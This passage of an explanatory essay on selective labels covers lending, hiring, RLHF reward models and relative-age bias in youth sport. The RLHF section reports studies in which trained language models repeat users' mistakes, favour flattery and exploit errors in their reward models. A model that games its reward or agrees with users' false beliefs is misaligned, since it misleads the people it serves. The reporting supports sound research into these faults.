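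Robust retraining nearly matched the loss of a lender that could see every outcome, and came closer to that lender's final model than any alternative did. Retraining on accepted applicants did worse, and adding data from earlier rounds barely helped, because much the same people had been rejected in those rounds. A method that weights cases by their chance of acceptance failed completely, since under a fixed threshold many applicants have no chance of acceptance. With stronger feedback, Chang and Wiens's method of filling in labels also matched the full-information lender's loss, although its model was further from that lender's, which is another reason not to judge a method by distance alone.

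The main experiment assumed that the lender knew the maximum rate at which the chance of repayment could change between similar applicants. The researchers also tried wrong values for this rate.

| Maximum rate the lender assumes | Distance from the full-information model |
|---|---|
| 0.15 (correct) | 0.212 |
| 50% too low | 0.159 |
| 50% too high | 0.282 |
| 0.287 (estimated from 2,000 random acceptances) | 0.363 |

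The loss was almost the same in all four cases. An underestimate came closest here because it narrowed the limits, but the guarantee then no longer holds, since the true chance of repayment may lie outside those limits.

The lender can't learn the correct rate from the applicants it accepts, because they reveal nothing about repayment below the threshold. Valdrighi and colleagues suggest asking experts for a cautious upper limit, or accepting some applicants at random, which means giving up the strict threshold for a while.

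### Accepting people the model would reject

*Exploration* means accepting some people with low scores to learn how they turn out. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) shows why retraining may never correct a fixed threshold. Suppose the first rule is too strict, and the training method changes decisions only when the model makes errors on its training data. If the model fits the accepted cases perfectly, there are no errors to correct, so the next rule still rejects everyone the old rule rejected. Retraining will then not reach the best rule, even if that rule is itself a simple threshold.

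Kilbertus and colleagues illustrate a milder version with a new bank that needs 70% of its loans repaid. The bank first lends to people above some credit score, then trains a model on the results and uses it from then on. When the initial cut-off was 650 or more, on a scale from 300 to 820, the resulting rule was practically useless. When the cut-off was lower, the rule was close to the best possible. Sample size does not explain the difference, because both cases used 10,000 credit scores.

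The proposed solution is an *exploring policy*, which gives every kind of applicant some chance of acceptance. One version accepts everyone above the threshold and accepts others with a probability that falls as their score falls. Training can then use inverse probability weighting, because nobody's chance is zero. A nonrandom rule such as "accept every twentieth applicant" can also work, because it too covers every kind of applicant.

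The researchers tested these policies on records of criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, over 200 rounds of decisions and retraining. The fixed threshold had a slight advantage at first, but the exploring policies soon made better decisions. After about 100 rounds, their total benefit, including losses from exploring, was also higher. The experiment treated the county's records as complete, although the researchers acknowledge that they probably have missing outcomes too.

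### How long to keep trying

An organisation also has to decide when to stop exploring. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) works out the best policy when all applicants look alike. A success is worth 1 − c, a failure −c and a rejection zero, so accepting people is worthwhile if their success rate is above c. The organisation doesn't know this rate, so it starts with a belief equivalent to having seen s₀ successes among n₀ people and updates it after every acceptance. Later outcomes are worth less, by a discount factor γ per applicant.

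Let p be the estimated success rate after n observations, and V the expected total reward from then on. Wei shows that

V(n, p) = max{ p − c + γ[ p·V(after a success) + (1 − p)·V(after a failure) ], 0 }.

An organisation can either accept the next person, which brings an immediate gain or loss as well as information, or stop accepting people. Stopping brings no new information, so an organisation that stops has no reason to start again.

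For example, let c = 0.6 and γ = 0.9, and suppose the organisation's belief is equivalent to having seen one success and one failure. The estimated success rate is 50%, so accepting the next person loses 0.1 on average. But if that person succeeds, the estimate rises to 67%, and accepting everyone from then on would be worth 0.67. Multiplied by the 50% chance of success and discounted once, that is 0.3, so the organisation gains at least 0.2 by accepting. If its belief rests on 100 successes and 100 failures, the estimate is also 50%, but one more result would hardly change it, so the organisation should stop accepting people. The threshold therefore starts low and rises towards c as labels accumulate. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) extends this to applicants with a limited number of distinct feature combinations by running a separate policy for each combination.

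Even the best policy can permanently prevent an organisation from learning that it has underestimated a group. In the example, if the first person fails, the estimate drops to 33% and the optimal choice is to stop accepting these applicants for good. If 80% of them would actually succeed, there is still a 20% chance that the first one fails and the organisation never accepts another. The policy is still optimal for the organisation because it values future outcomes less than present ones. Wei also shows that an organisation that cares only about its long-run average should never rule anyone out completely.

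### Exploration in hiring

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) examined exploration using 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in business and data analysis. Recruiters reject about 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and about 90% of interviews don't lead to a hire.

The researchers trained two models on the results of interviews from 2016 and 2017, then used each to choose interviewees from the 2018–19 applicants. The first model picks applicants with the highest predicted chance of getting and accepting a job offer. The second adds a bonus for uncertainty to that prediction, and the bonus is larger for people whose features are rare in the training data. An applicant with a predicted chance of 20% and a bonus of 15 points would rank above one with a chance of 30% and a bonus of 2. The prediction plus the bonus is called an *upper confidence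 bound* because it is an optimistic estimate of the applicant's chance.

| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic interviewees | Interviews leading to a hire |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Model without exploration | 4.2% | 32% (estimate) |
| Model with exploration | 24.3% | 27% (estimate) |

The two estimates depend on how Li and colleagues filled in the results of interviews that never took place. They used inverse probability weighting, which assumes that recruiters didn't act on information missing from the data. This is more plausible here than for football coaches, because the recruiters never met the applicants and saw little that wasn't in the data. The company also assigned applicants to recruiters at random. If recruiters could spot quality that the data missed, the strict ones should have chosen better people than the lenient ones, but they didn't. Among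 applicants who were interviewed, both models' scores predicted who got hired, while the recruiters' apparent preferences did not.

There is therefore fairly good evidence that the exploring model does better than recruiters, but weaker evidence that it benefits from learning. Its estimated hiring rate was 5 points below the ordinary model's, and the researchers saw no sign that either model learned much over 16 months. To show a benefit, they ran simulations in which one group's applicants steadily improved until the company would have hired them all. When that group was Black applicants, whom the ordinary model rarely selected, the exploring model detected the improvement much sooner.

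The study may also understate how much a model can learn from exploration, because its models did not decide who was interviewed. If the exploring model selected 50 theatre graduates and recruiters had interviewed only 5 of them, it learned from 5 results instead of the 50 a live trial would have produced.

A more basic problem is that getting hired is itself a decision by the company, so this outcome is just a selection label from a later stage and may reflect the interviewers' prejudices. Li and colleagues accept this and present their result as an improvement by the company's own standards. Job performance would be a better test, but only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training period had performance ratings.

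### What exploring costs, and who pays

We can use the example cohort to compare what an academy loses by trying out children it would normally reject with what it loses by never trying them. An academy that takes the 400 highest scorers each year misses 83 of the 400 most able children. Suppose it sets aside 20 places for trials instead of giving them to the 20 lowest scorers it would have selected. The table shows how many of the 400 most able children it could expect among the 20, depending on who gets the places.

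| Who gets the 20 places | Children from the most able 400 |
|---|---|
| The usual 20 lowest scorers | 7 |
| Random children from all 3,600 rejected | 0.5 |
| Random children from the next 400 by score | 4 |
| Q4 children from the next 400 by score | 18 |

Choosing at random from everyone is wasteful, because most rejected children really are less able. If the academy instead chooses from those just below the threshold, it loses about 3 very able children a year, or 13 over five years. Over those five years, the trials would include about 15 children from Q4, nearly all of them among the most able, and about 35 from Q1, none of them among the most able. The academy could then correct its scores and gain 83 very able children every year.

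However, the coaches' score might measure ability perfectly. The trials would then replace 20 very able children a year with 20 less able ones, a loss of 100 over five years. If the coaches are wrong, the blind spot makes the academy miss almost that many in a single year, so the trials are worth running unless the academy is almost certain that its coaches are right.

An exploration bonus might lead the academy to select children from the last row of the table. Only 44 of the 400 children in its records come from Q4, so a model with birth quarter as a feature would make less certain predictions about late-born children and give them a larger bonus. This would work well here because Q4 children are rare in the records as a result of coaches wrongly rejecting them. But the bonus depends only on rarity, so it would also go to a group that coaches had been right to reject.

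The calculation also assumes that the academy waits for an outcome that doesn't include the age bonus. If it chooses ten-year-olds and measures them at eighteen, it waits eight years for the first results and misses another 83 children in each of those years. Coaches' ratings after one season would be available sooner, but they would include the age bonus again.

The harms and benefits also fall on different people. The children who lose their places to the trials are harmed, while the information gained helps later applicants. The academy could avoid this by paying for 20 extra places. A trial can also harm the person accepted. Wei points out that a borrower who defaults may end up with a damaged credit record. In bail decisions, the risk falls on possible victims of crime, and Kilbertus and colleagues consider it unacceptable to release defendants by coin toss. In policing, the residents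 of a district live with the extra patrols and searches.

A blind spot harms people who would have succeeded but never got the chance. Their losses don't appear in any record, while every failed trial does, so an organisation that looks only at its own data will tend to explore too little. Wei's model and that of Kilbertus and colleagues also leave out these losses, setting the value of a rejection at zero because nobody can observe what the rejected person lost. If rejecting a capable person does harm, the policies these models calculate as optimal stop exploring too early.

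## Reward models and other objectives learned from earlier choices

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. This makes its answers fluent but not necessarily useful. Developers therefore add a second training stage, often *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), whose objective is learned from recorded choices.

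1. The language model writes two answers to the same request.
2. A person, or another language model, chooses the better one.
3. Developers fit a *reward model*, which gives any answer a numerical score, to many such choices.
4. They train the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

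P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Suppose annotators choose A in 73 of 100 comparisons. The gap between the two scores that fits best is ln(73/27), or about 1. A gap of 2 would mean that they choose A 88% of the time. The predicted percentage depends only on the gap, so adding 10 to both scores doesn't change it.

Suppose that annotators choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. The reward model scores the longer answer higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. Its score is quality plus a length bonus, just as the coaches' score in the example cohort is ability plus an age bonus.

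Training the language model enlarges the effect of annotators' mild preference for long answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the standard idealised result, in which training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(kr) and then rescales the probabilities, where r is the answer's score and k is the strength of the training. If the original model wrote long and short answers equally often, the share of long ones becomes 60% at k = 1, 88% at k = 5 and 98% at k = 10. Stricter selection similarly enlarged the skew towards Q1 in the example cohort.

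### Selection in preference data

All three routes from selection to label are present here. Each label is an annotator's choice, so a reward model that fits the labels perfectly reproduces the annotators' habits along with their judgement. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people asked to make these choices often have no opinion, or form one on the spot from the context. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators from the data, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. Some of those verdicts would probably have changed whichever annotators were removed, because removing votes can reverse a close majority.

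Annotators also see only answers that an earlier model wrote. If that model never gives a two-line answer, the data contain no judgement of one, so the reward model must extrapolate to score one. Training then pushes the language model towards answers unlike those the annotators compared.

When developers collect another round of comparisons, the old reward has already shaped the answers. If both answers in every pair are long, annotators can't choose a short one.

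### Length, lists, hedging and agreement

Longer answers often contain more information, so a correlation between length and reward doesn't prove that a reward model is flawed. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore built pairs of answers that differed mainly in one trait. They studied length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the trait, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both versions. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority verdict with the choices of four reward models and three *LLM judges*, large language models prompted to compare answers.

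The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Part of that must be noise, since three votes are an imprecise measure of which of two similar answers people prefer. The disagreement rate also varied considerably by trait. The models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists too, so the models disagreed with them in only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than half the time. LLM judges chose the answer that flattered the user in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

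Bharadwaj and colleagues then examined 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers contained jargon, annotators had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. The imbalance is slight, but the reward models favoured jargon much more than people did in the controlled pairs. The models may have exaggerated a weak pattern. Jargon may also tend to appear in answers annotators liked for other reasons, such as detail.

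Developers have tried to remove the preference for length by curating their comparisons, and some have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a concise correct answer, an incorrect answer of similar length and a padded correct answer, with average lengths of 171, 184 and 477 words. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded. The oldest model preferred the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several newer ones preferred it less often when it was padded, so they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. The claim that reward models in general favour long answers is therefore out of date.

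All five preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to the same wrong answer prefaced by an expression of doubt. When the correct answer had such a preface, their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models favour agreement with users, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a reply. For each question they generated 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored all of them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of questions, and the corrections scored higher on the rest. The researchers suspect, but have not tested, that the problem is worst when the person who asked the question also judges the answers, because that person may share the misconception.

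### What training does to these traits

Shapira and colleagues tested whether selecting for high reward increases agreement. They used *best-of-N* selection, which draws N answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. As N increased, the share of answers that repeated the user's mistake rose on questions where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. A model trained with RLHF also repeated users' mistakes more often than the version it started from.

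Training often makes answers longer as well, but the cause is less certain. According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), Singhal and colleagues showed in 2024 that a reward based on length alone reproduced most of the improvement from RLHF. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward came from checklists of things an answer should contain or avoid, and average length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer answers satisfied more of the items about what to include, but not more of those about what to avoid. The study does not claim that the checklists caused the growth.

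Human preferences can't fully explain why answers get longer. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, point out that answers also get longer when the reward comes from an automatic check of the final result. They attribute this to models writing ever longer chains of reasoning for marginal gains.

An obvious remedy is to subtract points for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tried this with a 3-billion-parameter language model at three penalty strengths, including zero, with four training runs at each.

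| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens, or word fragments) | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers, but the model also became more confident and less accurate on trivia questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the shift. Hedging makes answers longer and reward models give it lower scores, so training with the penalty discourages it in two ways. This explains the extra confidence better than the lost accuracy. Perhaps the shorter answers also left out reasoning that would have led to the right result.

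Li, Lou and colleagues instead multiply the reward by a factor that shrinks as the answer gets longer. A worthless answer then gains nothing from being short, whereas subtracting a length penalty lets a model raise its score by writing less, however bad the answer. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the multiplicative method cut the average length from 12,885 to 8,760 tokens and raised the score from 41.0 to 44.0. Mathematics scores don't measure whether the model also became overconfident.

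Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a correction that removes a bias from one that moves it to another trait. Developers have to examine the new answers that the trained model writes. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods, and none came with enough evidence to rule out such a shift. In one case they re-examined, a correction had reduced the average correlation between reward and answer length from 0.316 to 0.037 when all questions were pooled. But among answers to the same question, which is the comparison that matters in training, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers.

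### Presentation order as a tracer

Length and agreement are poor tracers for artifacts because they sometimes bear on quality. A better tracer is the order in which a judge reads two answers, which has no bearing on their quality. It is the closest counterpart to birth date, with the advantage that a researcher can show the same judge the same pair in both orders.

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, did this with summaries of 200 newspaper articles by four language models. They kept the summaries about the same length, because longer ones had been winning 74% of comparisons. Four LLM judges then compared 1,200 pairs in both orders. Depending on the judge, they chose the same position both times, and so a different summary each time, in 24% to 53% of pairs.

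A judge that chose at random would contradict itself in half of all pairs, so a high rate doesn't prove a preference for one position. But random choices would favour both positions equally. When the article came before the summaries, the judge DeepSeek-V3.1 was 52 times as likely to choose the first position both times as to choose the second both times. When the article came after the summaries, it favoured the second position by 3.6 to 1. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the favoured position was the one next to the article. The advantage moved with the layout, much as the favoured birth months in football moved with the cut-off date.

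*MEDit-Bench* (2026) also helps separate the effect of order from random noise. An LLM judge compared videos edited by people with videos edited by AI. The human version won 55.6% of the time when it came first and 20.2% when it came second. Repeated runs in the same order agreed 83–87% of the time, so most of the difference came from the order.

The size of the effect varies between judges. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), the largest of three versions of one model chose the same position in both orders for 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so for 56%. Eight judges in *LLMAdBench* (2026) gave inconsistent verdicts after a swap 31.4% of the time on average, and the best judge did so 24.4% of the time. *BayesJudge* (2026) ran three judges on the same summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second position both times in 794 cases and the first in one, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the second both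 times in 68 cases and the first in 38. Many of these judges are small or older models, so the figures are a poor guide to the strongest current ones.

People seem less sensitive to order. Annotators in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) preferred the second answer more often, by a margin of 5.1%. Even that preference may not come from order, because stronger models may have written more of the second answers.

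Randomising the order removes this ambiguity and keeps the reward model from favouring answers because they were shown first. Suppose a judge chooses the first of two equally good answers 70% of the time. If a new model's answers always come first, the reward model learns a bonus of ln(70/30), or 0.85, for whatever distinguishes those answers. If the order is random, each answer wins half the time and the bonus is zero. The order effect still adds noise, which makes real differences look smaller. A true gap of 2 between a good answer and a bad one would shrink to about 1.75.

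Zarei and colleagues also let judges declare a tie and asked them to assess each criterion separately before deciding. Together, these changes reduced contradictions by 44–65%. This made the judges more consistent but not necessarily more accurate, because a judge that called every pair a tie would never contradict itself.

### Retraining the reward model

Developers can collect new comparisons of the trained model's answers and fit another reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated this for four rounds with small models. A much larger reward model stood in for the human annotators, so the researchers could measure the "true" score of every answer.

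In the first round, long training pushed the true score below zero because the language model exploited errors in its reward model. By the fourth round, the true score stayed positive, although the language model still exploited some errors and the gains had levelled off after the third round. Fitting each new reward model to the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the language model from its original version each round was safest, since versions that had already gone wrong often failed to recover.

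The experiment treats the stand-in's choices as correct by definition. Errors confined to one round's reward model are inherited artifacts, like the football coaches' favouritism towards one club, and new comparisons can correct them. An annotator's preference for long answers is a renewed artifact, because it would return with every batch of comparisons, and in a study of this design, satisfying it would count as success.

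### Training on model-generated text

The first stage of training has a feedback loop too, because text generated by language models ends up in the training data for later models. Early experiments showed that the quality of models can deteriorate over successive generations, which is called *model collapse*. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that collapse typically appears within a few generations when there is too little fresh human data, and describes it as inevitable when there is none.

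Sampling helps to explain this. Suppose an expression occurs in one sentence in 1,000. A sample of 1,000 sentences has a 37% chance of not containing it. A model trained only on that sample may never produce the expression, in which case it will also be missing from the text used to train the model's successors. The hospital that stopped offering ECMO to certain patients similarly lost evidence about them.

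In the most severe version of these experiments, generated text replaced all the human text. Later work kept the human text and added generated text to it, which reduced the damage. Researchers disagree about whether this prevents collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites one analysis in which collapse persists when real and generated data are mixed, and an argument from another that accumulating data only delays it. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied. *ForTIFAI* (2025) changes the training to ignore words the model already predicts with high confidence. Models trained this way tolerated over 2.3 times as much generated text before collapse began.

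Hardt applies his analysis of retraining to this problem and reaches a more optimistic result. Let P* be the distribution of the next word in human text, P_t the distribution that model t produces, and λ the share of generated text in the next training set. With unlimited data and a perfect fit,

P_{t+1} = (1 − λ)P* + λP_t.

Each round multiplies the model's distance from human text by λ. Even if 90% of the text is generated, more than half of the original error is gone after seven rounds. The error also disappears eventually if the human share shrinks over time, provided that the sum of the shares grows without limit. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet this condition, but shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on do not, and they leave half of the error permanently.

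Correction is far slower if developers keep all the old generated text, because the early mistakes stay in the pool. If 10% of each round's additions are human-written and the starting pool is as large as one round's additions, Hardt's formula implies that halving the error takes about 1,500 rounds.

This is compatible with the finding that accumulating data helps, because the two results concern different errors. The collapse experiments start with good human text, and keeping it protects against the loss of rare expressions. Hardt calculates how quickly a flaw in the starting pool fades. Under his assumptions, a model trained only on its own output would not change at all, so sampling losses can't occur. His result is good evidence that a modest supply of human text can make an inherited error fade, but it doesn't establish how much is needed to offset new losses in every round.

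Selection also affects generated text, since people tend to publish the answers they like. *SynthSentry* (2026) cites a proof that retraining on outputs chosen by people optimises human preferences if the choices are reliable. If the people choosing are biased towards lists or flattery, retraining will make the model produce more of those too.

### Rejected answers can be judged again

As in youth sport, the label mixes quality with whatever else swayed the person choosing. But rejection doesn't change an answer, whereas a rejected boy misses years of coaching. Developers can give the rejected answer to another annotator, swap the order in which the answers appear, strip out the padding, or generate a hundred more answers to the same question. This exploration takes some computing time and an annotator's attention, but no child loses a place in a squad. Developers can therefore fill many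 gaps in their data that an academy can't avoid.

Hockey scouts can eventually check their draft choices, if imperfectly, against players' careers. Developers often have no later outcome to check an annotator's choice against. In programming and arithmetic, they can replace preferences with tests, because they can run a program or verify a sum. For advice about a family quarrel, the annotator's choice may be the only evidence they ever get of whether the advice was good.

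What counts as an artifact is also less clear for reward models than for football selection. Nobody wants a footballer because he was born in January, but people may want answers written as lists. Whether a reward model is wrong to favour lists depends on whether its developers want the answer people choose or the one that serves them best, and comparisons record only which answer people chose.

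## Interventions tested against the birth-date skew

An academy can't restore the years of coaching a rejected boy missed, so remedies in sport have to act before or during selection. In 2021 the Royal Netherlands Football Association (KNVB) asked the public for ideas. Kelly and colleagues received 185 responses containing 143 usable proposals, which they sorted into three classes by what each would change.

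| What changes | Kinds of remedy, with the number of proposals |
|---|---|
| Observers (19) | Raising awareness (11), showing selectors the players' relative ages (5), objective skill tests (3) |
| Selection rules (46) | Letting younger players play in a lower age group (19), quotas (10), delayed selection (8), a cap on a team's average age (6), grouping by age and physical growth together (2), corrective adjustment (1) |
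| Competition structure (78) | Different age bands (25), a rotating cut-off date (23), a new fixed cut-off date (18), grouping by something other than age (12) |

These 13 kinds of remedy were all in the research literature already, but researchers had tested only two of them in football: showing selectors the players' relative ages, and grouping players by both age and growth. Some evidence is available on a few of the others, mostly from other sports. Testing remains rare. Kelly and colleagues report in their editorial that, of 23 articles in a 2025 collection on relative age, three examined remedies and only one evaluated a remedy in use.

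None of the sports studies below tested how a remedy affects a model trained on the resulting decisions, so the comparisons with model training are inferences from how each remedy works.

### Shirt numbers that show age

In *Age-ordered shirt numbering reduces the selection bias* (2017), Mann and van Ginneken tested 25 scouts from PSV Eindhoven, a leading Dutch club. The scouts watched films of two 20-minute matches between under-11 players and ranked eight players in each match by potential. One group had no information about age, a second had a list of birth dates, and a third had the list and also knew that the shirt numbers ran from the oldest player to the youngest.

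The researchers measured bias as the correlation between a scout's ranking and the players' order of age. A correlation of 1 means the scout ranked the players from oldest to youngest, and 0 means the ranking was unrelated to age.

| Information | Scouts | Average correlation with age |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 0.24 |
| Birth dates on paper | 8 | 0.19 |
| Birth dates and age-ordered shirts | 8 | −0.01 |

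The correlation was significantly lower in the group that saw numbered shirts than in either of the other groups. The list of birth dates made no significant difference by itself, although 22 of the 25 scouts already knew about the relative age effect and the invitation had told them all what the study was about. This suggests that remedies that rely on raising awareness may not work. The shirts may have worked because they showed the order of age directly or because the scouts didn't have to look away from the match, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

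A correlation of zero doesn't show that the scouts had become better at spotting talent. In one of the matches, the visiting academy's players were mostly born in the first half of the year. When coaches have already favored early-born players in selecting a squad, its late-born players tend to be better, as in the example cohort. An accurate ranking of such a squad might therefore have a correlation below zero.

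The experiment also can't show what would happen over several seasons. Scouts at a club see the same boys many times, discuss them with colleagues and hear how earlier choices turned out. They might pay less attention to the shirt numbers as they got used to them. Nobody followed the filmed boys to find out whether the rankings made with numbered shirts were better predictions.

Shirt numbers assigned in order of age can hide how far apart players are in age. Boys born on 1 January, 2 January and 1 March would wear 1, 2 and 3, although the first two are practically the same age. Mann and van Ginneken suggest skipping some numbers to show the larger gaps.

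*Age-ordered shirt numbering in youth ice hockey* repeated the football study with 27 scouts, who watched a 60-minute under-13 game under the same three conditions. The preliminary results suggest that the numbered shirts might strengthen the preference for older players. Both experiments were small and their results point in opposite directions, so a hockey club has little reason to expect the benefit found in football.

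*Player-labelling as a solution to overcome maturation selection biases in youth football* was a randomised study of shirts numbered by biological maturity. Researchers in Switzerland had scouts rank 24 under-11 boys. According to Sweeney, Taylor and MacNamara (2023), in *Push and Pull Factors*, scouts who knew each boy's maturity tended to favour the less mature players, while scouts without this information showed no maturity bias. If so, the labels introduced a bias.

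Numbered shirts are most like correcting a feature in model training, because the scout judges what he sees relative to the player's age. If the correction works, it also improves the labels for any model trained on the scout's choices. But giving birth dates to a model trained on biased choices can strengthen the bias.

### Correcting sprint and swimming times

Researchers can correct for age with arithmetic when performance is measured as a time or a distance. In *Relative Age Effects in Athletic Sprinting and Corrective Adjustments as a Solution*, Romann and Cobley (2015) applied a four-step method to the best 60-metre times of 7,761 Swiss boys aged 8 to 15.

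1. For each year of age, fit a straight line relating sprint time to exact age.
2. Use the slope of the line to estimate how much faster boys become in a year. The estimate is 1.04 seconds at age eight, 0.67 at ten and 0.42 at fifteen.
3. Reduce each boy's time in proportion to how long after 1 January he was born.
4. Rank the boys by their corrected times.

For example, a ten-year-old boy born on 13 February ran a time of 8.92 seconds, and another born on 18 November ran 9.17. The correction changes these times to about 8.85 and 8.6, so the younger boy moves ahead.

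| Group | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All runners | 29.5% | 25.8% | 25.2% | 19.6% |
| Fastest 10%, actual times | 45.7% | 26.5% | 18.8% | 9.1% |
| Fastest 10%, corrected times | 24.5% | 25.6% | 26.2% | 23.7% |

Birth dates in the fastest tenth were heavily skewed even though no coach had chosen the group. Ranking children by stopwatch times alone produces the skew if people treat a time at age ten as a measure of lasting talent.

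The correction brought the fastest tenth close to an even split of birth dates, but Romann and Cobley estimated the slopes from the same boys they tested it on, which favours the correction. A stricter test would use one season's slopes to correct the next season's times. The study also didn't change any real selection, so it can't show whether the boys who moved up would have become better sprinters.

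An even split may not have been the right result, because more early-born than late-born boys took part. The percentages imply that about 15% of the Q1 runners and 5% of the Q4 runners were in the fastest tenth before the correction, and about 8% and 12% afterwards. If runners from every quarter were equally talented, the figure for each should be 10%. Perhaps the correction was slightly too large for the fastest boys, since a year's growth may save a slow runner more time than a fast one.

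The correction is also based on the average effect of age, so a December-born boy who has matured early gets the full allowance for being young, although he may already be as physically developed as his January-born rivals. Exact age explained only 14% of the variation in times among eight-year-olds and 8% among fifteen-year-olds.

The right correction removes exactly the age bonus from each child's score. For the example cohort, the table shows whom the coaches would select after corrections of different sizes, and how many of the 400 most able children they would miss.

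| Size of correction | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Most able children missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 169 | 114 | 73 | 44 | 83 |
| Half the right size | 134 | 109 | 87 | 69 | 44 |
| Right size | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| One and a half times | 69 | 87 | 109 | 134 | 44 |
| Twice the right size | 44 | 73 | 114 | 169 | 83 |

Suppose a Q1 child has an ability of 1.6 and a Q4 child has an ability of 1.2, and their uncorrected scores are 1.975 and 0.825. The right correction gives 1.6 and 1.2, while a correction twice as large gives 1.225 and 1.575, which puts the less able child ahead. The doubled correction reverses the original skew and misses just as many of the most able children as no correction would. In this example, any correction smaller than the doubled one is better than none, even if it is somewhat too large.

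If an athletics club used Romann and Cobley's slope for eight-year-olds to correct the times of thirteen-year-olds, the correction would be almost twice as large as it should be. *Relative age effects in track-and-field* describes an earlier attempt to adjust the results of world-class 16- and 17-year-olds. The adjustment reduced or removed the skew among the 16-year-olds but left a stronger one among 17-year-olds in the 100 and 200 metres.

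In swimming, Cobley and colleagues estimated the effect of age from repeated measurements over several years. When they ranked swimmers by corrected times, Kelly and colleagues report, the skew largely disappeared across age groups and selection levels. Difernand, De Larochelambert and colleagues (2023) calculated a separate correction for each event from 5.3 million results (*Corrective adjustment methods for relative age effects on French young swimmers' performances*). Hogan, Abbott and colleagues (2022) instead adjusted girls' 100-metre front-crawl times for maturity and concluded that the method suits only some age groups (*Maturation-based Corrective Adjustment Procedures (Mat-CAPs) in youth swimming*).

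Sweeney and colleagues doubt that such corrections would work in team sports, where many other things affect performance. A football academy could correct a sprint test, but it has no comparable formula for how well a boy reads the game. Correcting the sprint test would amount to correcting a feature before a model is trained on it.

### Quotas and delayed selection

A quota restricts whom coaches may choose without changing how they judge players. Kelly and colleagues say that nobody has yet evaluated quotas as a remedy for the relative age effect, but Norway offers some evidence. The Trøndelag football association required that at least 40% of the players at every stage of selection for its regional teams be born in the second half of the year. Lagestad and colleagues examined the results of the 2015/16 selection.

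The association's coaches chose four teams of 18 players, for boys and girls aged 13 and 14. The rule allowed each team no more than 10 players born in the first half of the year, but all four teams had between 12 and 14. Among the 13-year-old boys, the median birthday moved from 15 June at the first regional selection to 22 May at the second and 12 April in the final team. Coaches seemed to consider the rule at first, but increasingly disregarded it as competition for places grew.

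The study did not compare the region with a similar one that had no quota, so the skew might have been even worse without the rule. It does show that a quota needs enforcement, even when the organisation that wrote it also picks the final teams. Enforcement takes work, and according to Kelly and colleagues, the Belgian association has limited its own quotas to elite academy teams for now because of the administrative burden.

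The example cohort shows what a quota could achieve if coaches obeyed it.

| Rule | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Most able children missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No quota | 169 | 114 | 73 | 44 | 83 |
| At least 40% from the second half of the year | 145 | 95 | 98 | 62 | 45 |
| 50% from each half | 122 | 78 | 122 | 78 | 44 |
| 25% from each quarter | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Raising the quota from 40% to 50% barely helps, because coaches still prefer the older children within each half of the year. A quota for each quarter works perfectly here, but only because the quarters don't differ in ability and all children in a quarter get the same age bonus. If few late-born children had applied, or the best of them had already quit, the same quota would give places to weaker players. Sweeney and colleagues also object that quotas stop coaches from considering a child's individual circumstances.

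In model training, the equivalent of a half-year quota is to leave the scores unchanged and select the highest scorers from each group. The scores remain biased within each group, just as the coaches' preferences do under the quota.

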